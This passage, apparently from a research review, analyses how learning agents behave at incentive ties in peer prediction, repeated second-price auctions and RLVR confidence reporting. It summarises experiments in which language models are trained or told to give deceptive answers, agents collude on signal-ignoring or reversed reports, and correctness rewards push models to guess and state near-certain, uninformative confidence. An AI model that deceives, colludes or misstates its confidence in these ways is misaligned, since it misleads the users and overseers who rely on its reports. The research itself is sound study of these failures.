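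The theorems also describe only what happens near an equilibrium over unlimited time, so they can't be used to predict where a typical run will go or how far it will get before the developers stop it. Even with strict incentives, a run that starts far from one equilibrium may end at another. In some games, learning never settles. Flokas and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, continuous-time FTRL can circle an equilibrium forever.

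The outcome also depends on the update rule. Ordinary policy gradient slows each player's changes as its policy approaches an extreme, so checking declines much more slowly than under replicator dynamics. The total amount of checking then grows without limit, and the probability of truth keeps rising toward 100%. With the same starting probabilities and c = 0.5, replicator dynamics stops at 31% truth. Policy gradient passes that level at about time 60 and 50% at about time 290, but does not reach 90% until about time 216,000. Developers would almost certainly stop training long before the policy became almost fully truthful.

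Neural policies differ from FTRL in two further respects. FTRL keeps a separate payoff total for each action, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many situations. FTRL's regularizer also loses influence as the totals grow, while a KL penalty with a fixed β keeps pulling the policy towards the reference model. The theorems are therefore good evidence about how incentives work in repeated games, but not forecasts of how a language model will behave.

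### Strict incentives for truth and for its mirror image

Making truthful reporting strictly better than every lie protects it only against small departures. Peer prediction methods show why. They reward people or models by comparing their reports with one another when nobody can check the reports. Typical uses include labelling data and grading fellow students' work.

Paying for simple agreement would fail, because two people could earn the full amount by always answering "yes". The Correlated Agreement mechanism avoids this by subtracting a payment for agreement between unrelated tasks. If Alice reports aₜ on task t and Bob reports bₜ, Alice receives

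(1 if aₜ = bₜ, otherwise 0) − (1 if aₜ = bₜ₋₁, otherwise 0).

Suppose each task gives Alice and Bob a private signal of 0 or 1. Both signals are 1 with probability 0.4, both are 0 with probability 0.4, and they differ the rest of the time. Truthful reports agree on the same task 80% of the time and across different tasks 50% of the time, so Alice earns 0.3 on average. Always giving the same report earns nothing, because it matches Bob equally often on both. Alice's average payments are these:

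| | Bob is truthful | Bob reverses his signal | Bob always gives the same report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is truthful | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Alice reverses her signal | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Alice always gives the same report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) shows that when each agent follows a fixed strategy and the signals are positively correlated, the mechanism has three types of equilibrium: both agents tell the truth, both reverse their signals, or both give uninformative reports. In the example, the truthful and reversal equilibria are strict, since an agent that changes strategy alone lowers its payoff by at least 0.3. In the uninformative equilibria, all strategies tie, because none earns anything against a peer who always gives the same report.

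The strictness theorem therefore implies that learners will converge to the truthful equilibrium if they start close enough to it, and to its mirror image, where every agent reverses its signal, if they start close enough to that. Suppose each of two agents can only report its signal truthfully or reverse it. Under replicator dynamics, both become truthful if their initial probabilities of truth add up to more than 1. Agents that start at 70% and 40% become truthful, while agents that start at 70% and 20% both end up reversing every signal, even though the first was usually truthful to begin with.

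The uninformative equilibria are much more fragile. If both agents give constant reports 97% of the time, tell the truth 2% of the time and reverse their signals 1% of the time, telling the truth earns 0.003 more than a constant report. This small advantage grows as truth-telling becomes more common.

A payment based only on the reports cannot distinguish truthful reporting from both agents reporting the opposite of their signals. Feng and colleagues therefore count either outcome as "truthful convergence", provided that both agents reach the same one. One additional fact, such as whether 1 is the more common signal, may be enough to tell the two outcomes apart.

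### Which learning agents find the truth

A common way to define a competent learner is to require no regret, which means that its average payoff eventually matches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. But a learner can meet this requirement while using only strictly dominated actions. In an example that Boone and Mertikopoulos adapt from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, two players choose between A, B, C and D. B always earns 1/3 less than A, and D always earns 1/3 less than C. If both players choose B in half the rounds and D in the other half, switching together, each earns 2/3 per round. Neither player has any regret. Always choosing A, for example, would have earned 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the other half, or 1/2 on average.

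Feng and colleagues prove a similar result for peer prediction. For any mechanism that bases its payments on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret algorithms never converge to truthful reporting. In their proof, two agents agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals, and some such sequence leaves neither agent with regret.

This proof shows that a learner can have no regret and still be dishonest, but it does not show that ordinary learners will become dishonest. The proof depends on coordination that two separately trained agents would be unlikely to find by chance. Copies of the same model might find it more easily because they tend to behave alike.

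Feng and colleagues also prove that some learning agents converge with probability 1 either to reporting truthfully or to always reporting the opposite signal. The result covers two agents under the Correlated Agreement mechanism, when each receives one of two possible signals and their signals are positively correlated. Each agent's algorithm must choose strategies using only their accumulated payoffs, treat the strategies alike, favour those with higher totals, and almost always choose a strategy that is far enough ahead. Exponential weights with a fixed learning rate satisfies these conditions.

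The proof uses the fact that a constant report can never build up a large lead. If a strategy always reports 1, the payment subtracts in each round exactly what the strategy gained for agreement in the round before, so its total stays between −1 and 1. Truthful and reversed reporting always have opposite totals, so each agent's progress depends on how far truthful reporting is ahead or behind.

If truth is well ahead for Alice but reversal is well ahead for Bob, their reports keep disagreeing and both leads shrink. When neither strategy is far ahead for either agent, there is always some chance that a run of similar signals will put the same strategy ahead for both. Once that strategy is far enough ahead for both, each agent is likely to use it, which increases its lead for the other.

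Sergey Alexeev found an error in the original version of the theorem, presented at NeurIPS 2022. The revised theorem adds a condition on how quickly exploration must fade. If an agent's chance of trying another strategy fell only in proportion to 1 divided by the lead, those chances would add up to infinity, and the agent would keep trying other strategies forever. Without the new condition, the proof still shows that the probability of using the shared strategy approaches 1.

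The paper's simulations add little support. Each algorithm ran 400 times for 800 rounds, but the code generated signals that did not meet the theorem's correlation condition. The convergence measure also counted pairs that settled on the same uninformative report.

The theorem does not establish how often agents learn truthful reporting rather than its mirror image. The algorithms start with no preference between the two, and the payment depends only on whether reports match, so we should expect each outcome about half the time. If pretraining makes most of a language model's reports truthful, peer prediction can strengthen that tendency, but it would strengthen the opposite tendency just as readily if the model started with that one.

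### A payment that cannot detect a reversed label

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and several others label each answer correct or incorrect. The method adjusts the probabilities of these answers and labels without changing the models' weights.

The method divides the tasks into two groups. For each pair of labelling models, it counts how often each of the four possible combinations of labels occurs in each group. It then calculates the determinant of each group's table of counts by multiplying the number of tasks both models labelled "correct" by the number both labelled "incorrect", and subtracting the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The payment is the product of the two determinants.

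Suppose that in each group of ten tasks, two models agree on "correct" four times and on "incorrect" four times, and disagree once in each direction. Each determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, so the payment is 225. If one model reverses all its labels, each determinant becomes 1 × 1 − 4 × 4 = −15, and the payment is still 225.

Truthful labelling is provably a dominant strategy, but this example shows that it is only weakly dominant. A model that reverses its labels loses nothing here, whatever the other models do, whereas under Correlated Agreement it would lose money if it were the only one to reverse. If each of three labelling models is either consistently truthful or consistently reversed, there are eight possible combinations. All eight pay the same, but the majority label is reliable in only four.

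The payment does discourage random errors. A model that reverses a share e of its labels at random earns, on average, (1 − 2e)² times the truthful payment, so it earns 64% of that payment whether it reverses 10% of labels or 90%. Small improvements therefore lead towards truth if the model starts with fewer than 50% of labels reversed, and towards complete reversal if it starts with more.

Chen and colleagues restrict each policy to a neighbourhood of a reference policy, such as truthful reporting. They report a proof that the policies converge to a truthful equilibrium under this restriction, which excludes the reversed policies that earn the same payment. Without the restriction, the payment would not produce that result from every starting point.

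In experiments, the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on benchmarks including ARC, MMLU and GPQA. Models with 7 billion parameters matched or outperformed some with 65 billion. These results suggest the models usually began on the truthful side, where peer rewards can help.

### Training a language model on its peers' answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train a model's weights. A small language model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

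log Pr(target answer | source answer) − log Pr(target answer).

An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what others will answer. In the Alice and Bob example, with natural logarithms and an expert that knows the true probabilities, each source averages 0.19 when both report their signals truthfully. If only one source reverses its signal, it averages −0.64, but if both do, each averages 0.19 again.

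Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that truthful reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. They conclude that models have an incentive to converge on honest and informative answers. But the theorem allows other equilibria with the same payoffs, so it does not establish convergence.

It also assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large, diverse groups, but guarantees only that a participant can gain at most a small amount, ε, by lying. For a trained policy, this guarantee is weaker protection than a tie, because training may reinforce lying even when the reward for it is small.

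In the main training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth the size, scored the answers without access to the correct ones. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This method worked better than asking either the same small model or a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

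This is encouraging evidence that a weak model can help restore truthfulness in a stronger one. But three of the four participants whose answers it scored were honest, and the answers stayed fixed during training, so the experiment did not test whether several models learning from one another would reach the truthful equilibrium.

The scores were less reliable for individual answers. In comparisons between honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. The correlation between average score and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to accompany lower accuracy.

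The experiments also varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. This resembles the mirror-image equilibrium, in which the highest-scoring report depends on what most others do.

Another experiment, with a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, measured how a participant's score would change if it alone switched from honesty to deception. Honesty generally scored better, even when most of the other participants were deceptive. This may be because open questions allow many different lies, unlike yes-or-no questions, which allow only one, and deceptive participants help the expert predict one another only if their lies are similar. That may protect honest answers in a varied group, but copies of one model could easily settle on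 the same lie.

The equilibrium theorems concern what happens when one participant changes its answer and the others do not. The training pairs compare answers from different participants, which can favour a different answer. If most participants shared a deception that the expert scored highly, this procedure would train the model to deceive, even if each participant could have earned more by switching to honesty while the others kept their answers.

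## Second-price auctions between learning bidders

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, so even a simple program can bid optimally without knowing anything about its rivals. But when two learning programs bid against each other thousands of times, the loser usually ends up bidding less than its value. Researchers have proved why this happens, designed a fix, and worked out what the fix costs the seller.

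Most of these results concern an algorithm called multiplicative weights. It gives every possible bid a weight, initially 1, and chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it calculates the payoff every bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid, and multiplies that bid's weight by e^(η × payoff), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, a payoff of 4 raises a bid's weight by about 4% relative to a bid with a payoff of 0. This is the softmax version of FTRL, applied one auction at a time. It gets more information than a policy gradient does, because it also learns from bids it didn't make.

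### How the losing bidder stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan study two learning programs, each with a fixed value for the item. Neither program may bid above its value, and a coin toss settles ties. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the program with the higher value ends up spreading its bids evenly between the two values, while the other keeps a positive probability on every bid from zero up to its own value. The program with the higher value then always wins and pays, on average, less than the other program's value.

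The proof works as follows for two bidders who value the item at 10 and 6 and bid whole numbers, with η = 0.01. The low bidder starts out equally likely to make each bid from 0 to 6, so it bids 6 with probability 1/7. This probability never falls, because a bid of 6 never earns less than a lower bid. Whenever the low bidder bids 6, the high bidder gains 4 from any bid between 7 and 10 and nothing from any bid below 6. The high bidder therefore shifts toward the higher bids, and its probability of bidding below 6 shrinks exponentially. On average, it bids below 6 in fewer than 270 auctions, however long the run lasts.

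The low bidder learns only from auctions in which the high bidder bids below 6, because otherwise every bid it could make earns zero and its weights don't change. A bid of 6 earns more than a bid of 5 only when the high bidder bids exactly 5, and then by half a unit on average, because a bid of 5 wins the coin toss half the time. This happens in about 45 auctions at most, so the total advantage of bidding 6 over 5 stays below about 23 units of payoff. At this learning rate, the truthful bid of 6 typically ends up no more than 25% more likely than a bid of 5, and the low bidder still sometimes bids zero.

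The high bidder also faces a tie, because bids of 7, 8, 9 and 10 all win at the same price. Their weights always change by the same factor, so these bids stay equally likely. This tie doesn't hurt the seller, but the loser's tie costs the seller money because the loser's bid sets the price.

In the simulations by Kolumbus and Nisan, one bidder valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. Truthful bids would have produced a price of 0.50, and a low bidder bidding at random would have produced about 0.25. The average price was 0.27. It was 0.26 with another learning algorithm, follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to each bid's total payoff and chooses the bid with the highest result. A version that gave less weight to older auctions also averaged about 0.26. The low bidder slightly favoured its higher bids because they had won a few auctions at the start.

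### Users who gain by misleading their own software

Advertisers often tell a program what an ad slot is worth to them and let it bid for them. An advertiser can gain by lying to their own program, even though a second-price auction gives bidders no reason to lie.

Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and the rival values it at 0.5. If both tell their programs the truth, the first user's program almost always loses. If this user claims a value of 1, the program behaves like the high bidder in the simulation. It wins almost every auction and pays about 0.27, so the user gains about 0.13 per auction. Exaggerating further helps more, because the program bids below 0.5 less often at the start and gives the rival fewer chances to learn. In the limit, the rival bids almost uniformly and the price falls to about half the rival's declared value. Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that the user who declares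 the higher value should declare as high a value as possible, if the rival's declaration is less than roughly twice that user's true value.

The losing user now also faces a tie, since every losing declaration earns zero. But these declarations affect the price, so the researchers could not predict the seller's revenue when users chose their declarations strategically.

A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, avoids this problem even though truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy there. The high bidder gains by lowering its bid, but if that bid falls below the low bidder's value, the low bidder can win at a profit, so it still has a reason to bid high. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that for a broad class of learning programs, including multiplicative weights, if bids settle into a stable pattern, the high bidder almost always wins and pays close to the low bidder's value.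 Users then have no lasting reason to mislead their programs.

Users can do even better if their programs can pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) shows that in second-price auctions, some user will always want to introduce such payments. In equilibrium, the bidders may keep almost all of the items' value while the seller's revenue shrinks towards zero. Such collusion is cheap because every losing bid gives the loser the same payoff, so even a tiny payment for bidding 0 makes that bid strictly best.

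### When the runner-up learns faster

The original proof assumed that both programs learn at the same rate. Aggarwal and colleagues allow the rates to differ and extend the result to truthful deterministic auctions in general, where the bids alone determine the winner and the price. They find that the runner-up, the bidder who would lose if both bid truthfully, converges to truthful bidding if it learns strictly faster than the winner. Otherwise, with probability at least 99%, it continues to bid below its value on average.

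"Strictly faster" here means that the ratio of the runner-up's learning rate to the winner's grows without limit as the planned number of auctions increases, so learning twice as fast is not enough. A smaller version of the auction shows why. The bidder who values the item at 10 can bid only 5 or 10, and the bidder who values it at 6 can bid only 3 or 6. Let p be the probability that the runner-up bids 6, q the probability that the winner bids 5, and r the runner-up's learning rate divided by the winner's.

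Bidding 6 earns the runner-up 1 more than bidding 3, but only when the winner bids 5. Bidding 10 earns the winner 4 more than bidding 5, but only when the runner-up bids 6. If time is measured so that the winner's learning rate is 1, the average changes are

d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = rq and d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = −4p.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating until q reaches zero gives

1 − p = (1 − p₀) × (1 − q₀)^(r/4),

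where p₀ and q₀ are the starting probabilities. If both start at 50%, the runner-up ends up bidding truthfully this often:

| Runner-up's learning rate relative to the winner's | Final probability of a truthful bid |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 51% |
| Equal | 58% |
| 4 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | almost 100% |

The auction has the same structure as the checker game, with the winner's low bids in place of checks. Truthful bidding gains an advantage only while the winner still bids low. With equal learning rates of 0.01, the winner bids 5 in only about 32 auctions in total, but truthful bidding would need a lead of about 460 units to be chosen with 99% probability.

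Halving both programs' learning rates doesn't strengthen the runner-up's final preference for truth, because the winner takes twice as long to stop bidding low but the runner-up learns half as much from each of those auctions. The number of auctions in which the winner bids low is inversely proportional to its learning rate, so the runner-up's final preference depends on the ratio of its own rate to the winner's. If this ratio grows without limit, the preference becomes arbitrarily strong. For example, if the winner's rate is 1/√T and the runner-up's is 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of auctions, the ratio is 10 for 10,000 auctions and 100 for 100 million.

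A seller can't usually arrange for the loser to learn faster. Aggarwal and colleagues note that if the programs' learning rates are set before two users draw their values from the same distribution, the runner-up fails to become truthful with probability at least one half. A reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, doesn't solve the problem either, because when both values exceed the reserve, the runner-up's bid still helps set the price and is still too low.

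### Settings where learners do reach truthful bids

Other researchers have found that learning programs do bid truthfully in second-price auctions. Their results don't contradict the theorem, because they rely on assumptions under which the losing bidder keeps learning.

In a 2021 model by Zhe Feng, Guru Guruganesh and co-authors, as Aggarwal and colleagues describe it, each bidder draws a new value before every auction, and every possible value has a substantial probability. Bids then converge to the truth because rivals' bids vary enough to keep breaking the tie between truthful and untruthful bids. In the earlier example of a rival who bids at random from 0 to 12, the truthful bid earned an average of 1/24 more per auction than the nearest lie. At a learning rate of 0.01, this difference makes the truthful bid 99 times as likely as that lie after about 11,000 auctions at the same value.

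Another difference, which Kolumbus and Nisan point out, is that all the programs in the 2021 model start with a long period of uniformly random bidding. This gives the runner-up many chances to win before its rival learns to outbid it. In the auction with two bids each, 1,000 auctions of random bidding would give truthful bidding an average lead of 500 units. At a learning rate of 0.01, the runner-up would then bid truthfully 99.3% of the time, and later auctions would not reduce that share.

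Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated Q-learning bidders in 2022. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. The bidders converged to truthful bids in second-price auctions but learned to collude in first-price ones. Aggarwal and colleagues say that updating only one estimate at a time is one of the main reasons.

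Continued experimentation could also help the loser, whatever the learning algorithm. In the auction with two bids each, suppose the winner chose its bid at random in 2% of auctions. It would then bid 5 in at least 1% of all auctions, and the lead of the loser's truthful bid over its other bid would keep growing. With η = 0.01, the loser would reach 99% truthful bidding in a little over 40,000 auctions.

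Aggarwal and colleagues argue that whether bids become truthful depends mainly on whether the same bidder always has the highest value. This can happen when values are fixed, but also when they change constantly. If one advertiser always valued the slot far more than the other, the loser would still have nothing to learn. A seller who wants to know whether bids will be truthful should therefore look at how often the ranking of bidders changes, as well as at the auction's rules.

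### Repairing the auction with a little randomness

If the ranking doesn't change by itself, the seller can add randomness to the auction. Aggarwal and colleagues do this with an auction that is strictly incentive compatible whatever the rivals bid.

In the staircase auction, bids are between 0 and 1. The seller picks one of two bidders at random, ignoring their bids, and gives that bidder the item with a probability equal to their bid. The payment rule makes truthful bidding best. The seller can produce the same result by drawing a price at random between 0 and 1 and selling the item at that price if the chosen bidder bid at least that much. A bidder with value v who bids b then loses (v − b)²/4 on average compared with bidding v, because bidding too low misses some profitable prices and bidding too high accepts some unprofitable ones. The loss has the same quadratic form as the Brier score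 and doesn't depend on the rival's bid.

The guarantee covers mean-based programs, which rarely choose a bid that has performed much worse than another. Once a bid's total payoff is more than δT below another's, the program chooses it with probability at most δ, where T is the planned number of auctions and δ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights has this property, with δ roughly equal to 1/√T.

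The convergence lemma follows almost at once. If the incentive gap γ is positive, truth gains at least γ on every other bid in each auction, so after

δT/γ

auctions its lead over every lie is at least δT. Each lie then has a probability of at most δ. With a million auctions, δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, this takes 100,000 auctions. As the strictness theorem suggests, a positive gap lets truth's advantage accumulate without limit. The lemma is stronger in one respect, because truth is best whatever the others bid and the programs need not start near the truthful equilibrium.

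The staircase auction is a poor way to sell things because it often gives the item to the lower bidder or to nobody. With truthful bidders who value the item at 1 and 0.5, its average revenue is about 0.31, compared with 0.50 in a second-price auction. The repair therefore uses the staircase auction only a small share of the time. If the seller runs it with probability q and the second-price auction otherwise, the combined auction has a gap of at least qγ, because lying is never better than telling the truth in the second-price auction. With q = 10%, average revenue from truthful bidders in this example would be about 0.48, slightly less than the 0.50 from the second-price auction alone but far more than the 0.27 that the second-price auction earned from learning bidders.

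The share can shrink as the number of auctions grows. Aggarwal and colleagues show that q = 2δ/γ is enough, so over a very long run of auctions the combined auction treats any given set of bids almost exactly as the original does. The same method works for any truthful auction and any number of bidders. With this method, each program learns to bid the value it was given whatever the others do, so any gain from misleading one's own software shrinks towards zero.

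Economists had good reason to overlook this use of randomness, because Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that, under standard conditions, no auction earns more from rational bidders than a second-price auction with the right reserve price. With learning bidders, the randomized version earns strictly more in the long run.

### What the repair costs

Aggarwal and colleagues measure the cost against the revenue that a second-price auction would earn from truthful bidders. A seller who uses one fixed mixture throughout loses money in two ways. Until the bidders become truthful, which takes about √T/(qγ) auctions, their low bids reduce the price. The staircase auction also loses money in a share q of all T auctions. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss is

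√T/(qγ) + qT.

A larger q shortens the learning period but raises the permanent loss. The two terms are equal when q = 1/(√γ × T^(1/4)), which gives a total loss of order T^(3/4). The paper proves that no single truthful auction can guarantee a better rate.

The seller can do better by running only the strict auction until the bidders have learned to bid truthfully, then switching to the ordinary second-price auction. This reduces the loss to about √T, and no schedule of truthful auctions can guarantee a better rate. For 100 million auctions, T^(3/4) is 1 million and √T is 10,000. The seller must fix the date of the switch in advance, because a date that depended on the bids would give bidders a new reason to misreport.

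These rates leave out the effect of how finely bidders can choose their bids. With steps of 0.1, the staircase auction has a gap of 0.0025. If δ is 1/√T, the strict phase in a run of 100 million auctions would last about 4 million auctions, or 4% of the run. With steps of 0.01, the gap is a hundred times smaller, and the strict phase would need to last longer than the whole run. No other auction avoids this problem, because the probability of winning can rise by at most 1 in total across all possible bids, so a finer scale must leave some neighbouring bids with almost the same payoff. But the seller may not need to eliminate every small lie, since a bid of 0.49 instead of 0.50 costs little revenue.

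Switching back to the ordinary auction also relies on the programs retaining what they learned in the strict phase. Under multiplicative weights, truthful bidding can't lose the advantage it gained in that phase. In a neural network, later updates from other tasks could change the losing bids, and the ordinary auction wouldn't correct them. Continuing to use the strict auction a small share of the time might then be worth its higher cost.

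### Language models as bidders

Recent tests with language models mostly ask how models bid when a prompt explains the rules, which is a different question from what they would learn through rewards. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, gave five models a private value and told them to maximize expected profit. Three copies of the same model competed in each second-price auction. The table gives the average distance between bid and value, as a percentage of the average value, and the direction of bids that missed by more than 2%:

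| Model | Average distance | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | About two thirds too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | All too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 94% too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | Only one error |

Most of the models that made errors bid too low, whereas people in similar experiments usually bid too high. GPT-5-mini, the only model in the group that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly its value.

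The low bids resemble those of a losing multiplicative-weights program, but they have a different cause. The models had no rewards to learn from, and low bids did not earn the same on average as truthful ones. Values ranged from 0 to 49, and a model didn't know its rivals' values, so a low bid could lose an auction that it would have been profitable to win. If a model values the item at 30 and faces two truthful rivals, bidding 30 earns about 3.75 on average. Bidding 3.3 less reduces this by about 0.13, so truthful bidding is strictly best, though by a small margin.

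In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B for a short plan before each bid, and found evidence that the models misunderstood the auction. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one.

Changing how the auction was presented brought bids closer to the models' values, although the incentives stayed the same. In one version, the price rose step by step and each model decided whether to stay in. GPT-4o's average bid moved from 3.3 below its value to 0.5 below, and Gemma's from 5.3 below to 0.3 below. In another version, Zhu and colleagues kept sealed bids but told the models that a bid decides whether they win, not what they pay. The average error across the four models fell from 3.20 to 1.95. They chose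 models that make enough mistakes to study, and they note that more capable models that already bid close to truthfully have little to gain from such help.

Repeating the auction did not have the same effect. Shah and colleagues showed models the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning. The models' weights were fixed, so they could have improved only by using the history in the prompt.

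Studies that train bidders have left this question open. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes language-model agents that bid for tasks, but reinforcement learning trains only a small separate network that sets the bids. In second-price auctions, the designers set each bid equal to the agent's value. *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies GRPO to second-price auctions, but the policy it trains is not a language model. The policy adjusts an existing bidding controller, and the paper evaluates the result by clicks and conversions instead of truthfulness.

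The theory suggests that a language model trained with GRPO to bid against a rival with a permanently higher value would stop updating once the rival had learned to bid above the model's value, because every bid in a group would then lose and earn zero. A model that started with GPT-5-mini's habits would probably keep bidding truthfully, and one that started with GPT-4o's would probably keep bidding too low. If the developer redrew both bidders' values before each auction, rewards should push either model towards truthful bidding.

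## Confidence statements and reasoning text that the reward does not score

In RLVR, a language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers and may state how confident it is, but the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Stated confidence is a good test of whether a model is honest when honest and dishonest reports earn the same reward, because researchers can compare it with how often the model is right.

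### Why a correctness reward is flat in stated confidence

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly and states a confidence c. If it earns f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, its expected reward is

E(c, p) = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c).

A correctness reward sets f to 1 and g to 0, so the expected reward is p for every stated confidence c. This is the tie described in the first section.

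*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which choices of f and g encourage both honest confidence and real effort. It calls a pair weakly non-hackable if it meets three conditions. As stated confidence rises, the reward for a right answer must never fall and the reward for a wrong answer must never rise. Stating the true probability must be at least as good as stating any other. An honest model's expected reward must never fall as its chance of being right increases. In a strictly non-hackable pair, none of these rewards may stay level, and stating the true probability must be better than stating any other.

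They prove that every weakly non-hackable pair has a function h(c), never above zero, for which

f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c × h(c).

Putting these into the formula for expected reward gives its slope:

dE/dc = (c − p)h(c).

When h is negative, expected reward rises as c approaches p from either side. Under a correctness reward, h is zero everywhere, so expected reward does not change with c. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. This reward has h = −2 and is strictly non-hackable.

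### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Guessing is different, because a correctness reward gives a strict incentive to guess instead of declining to answer, as the first section explained.

Tan and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from two documents, to measure the effect of training with a correctness reward. They removed both documents from a third of the questions, so the models had to rely on what they already knew. Before training, Qwen 3 (4B) declined to answer 27% of these questions and Gemma 4 (E2B) declined 42%. After training, they declined 6% and 0.3%. Accuracy rose from 11% to 21% for Qwen and from 9% to 17% for Gemma, so the extra guesses earned reward.

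A Brier penalty weakens the incentive to guess. A model that reports its true chance p of being right earns p² on average, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 instead of the 0.1 it would earn without the penalty. If the model states 50% confidence in that guess, it earns −0.15 on average, less than it would earn by declining to answer with a confidence of zero. After training with this reward, Qwen still declined 25% of the hard questions, but Gemma declined only 3%.

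A fall in admissions of ignorance is therefore not evidence about ties. To find out what training does at a tie, we need to look at the confidence models state when they do answer.

### Asking for confidence only after training

Damani and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. They trained one version with only a correctness reward (RLVR) and another with both that reward and the Brier penalty, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

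They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. A model whose answers are right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure, and so on for every band, has an error of zero. They also tested the models on six other datasets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense:

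| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always reported 100% confidence and was right 63.0% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37. With 53.9% accuracy, the error would be 0.46. Both figures match the RLVR results, so the RLVR model seems to have reported nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Its calibration on HotpotQA was still better than the untrained model's, but only because it answered more questions correctly.

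The RLVR model's stated confidence also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the RLVR model scored 0.50 on HotpotQA. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers scored 0.72, so the model had usable information about which answers were likely to be right, but its confidence statements did not reflect it.

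This is weak evidence of drift, however, because Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model for its confidence only when they tested it. The model never produced a confidence statement during training, so training could not directly make any such statement more or less likely. The change must have come through shared weights or from the model's response to an unfamiliar request.

The two models also received different requests, since RLCR had been trained to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.09. The analysis therefore explains little of the difference, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the Brier penalty from that of practice at stating confidence.

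### Asking for confidence throughout training

Tan and colleagues provide a cleaner test because their models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 after every answer during training. With a correctness reward, a model earned the same whichever whole number it stated. Tan and colleagues trained three models, using HotpotQA, their modified version of it, and two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath.

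Average stated confidence follows from the accuracy and average overconfidence that they report:

| Model and questions | Confidence before | Confidence after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), BigMath | 95% | 99% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), DeepMath | 93% | 99% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), HotpotQA | 90% | 99% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), modified HotpotQA | 81% | 97% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
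| Qwen 3 (4B), modified HotpotQA | 75% | 81% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 (4B), DeepMath | 86% | 91% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 (E2B), modified HotpotQA | 76% | 98% | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Confidence rose in all seven cases, and in five it became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen 3's confidence kept most of its usefulness, but the model's DeepMath result is unreliable because more than half of its test outputs broke the required format.

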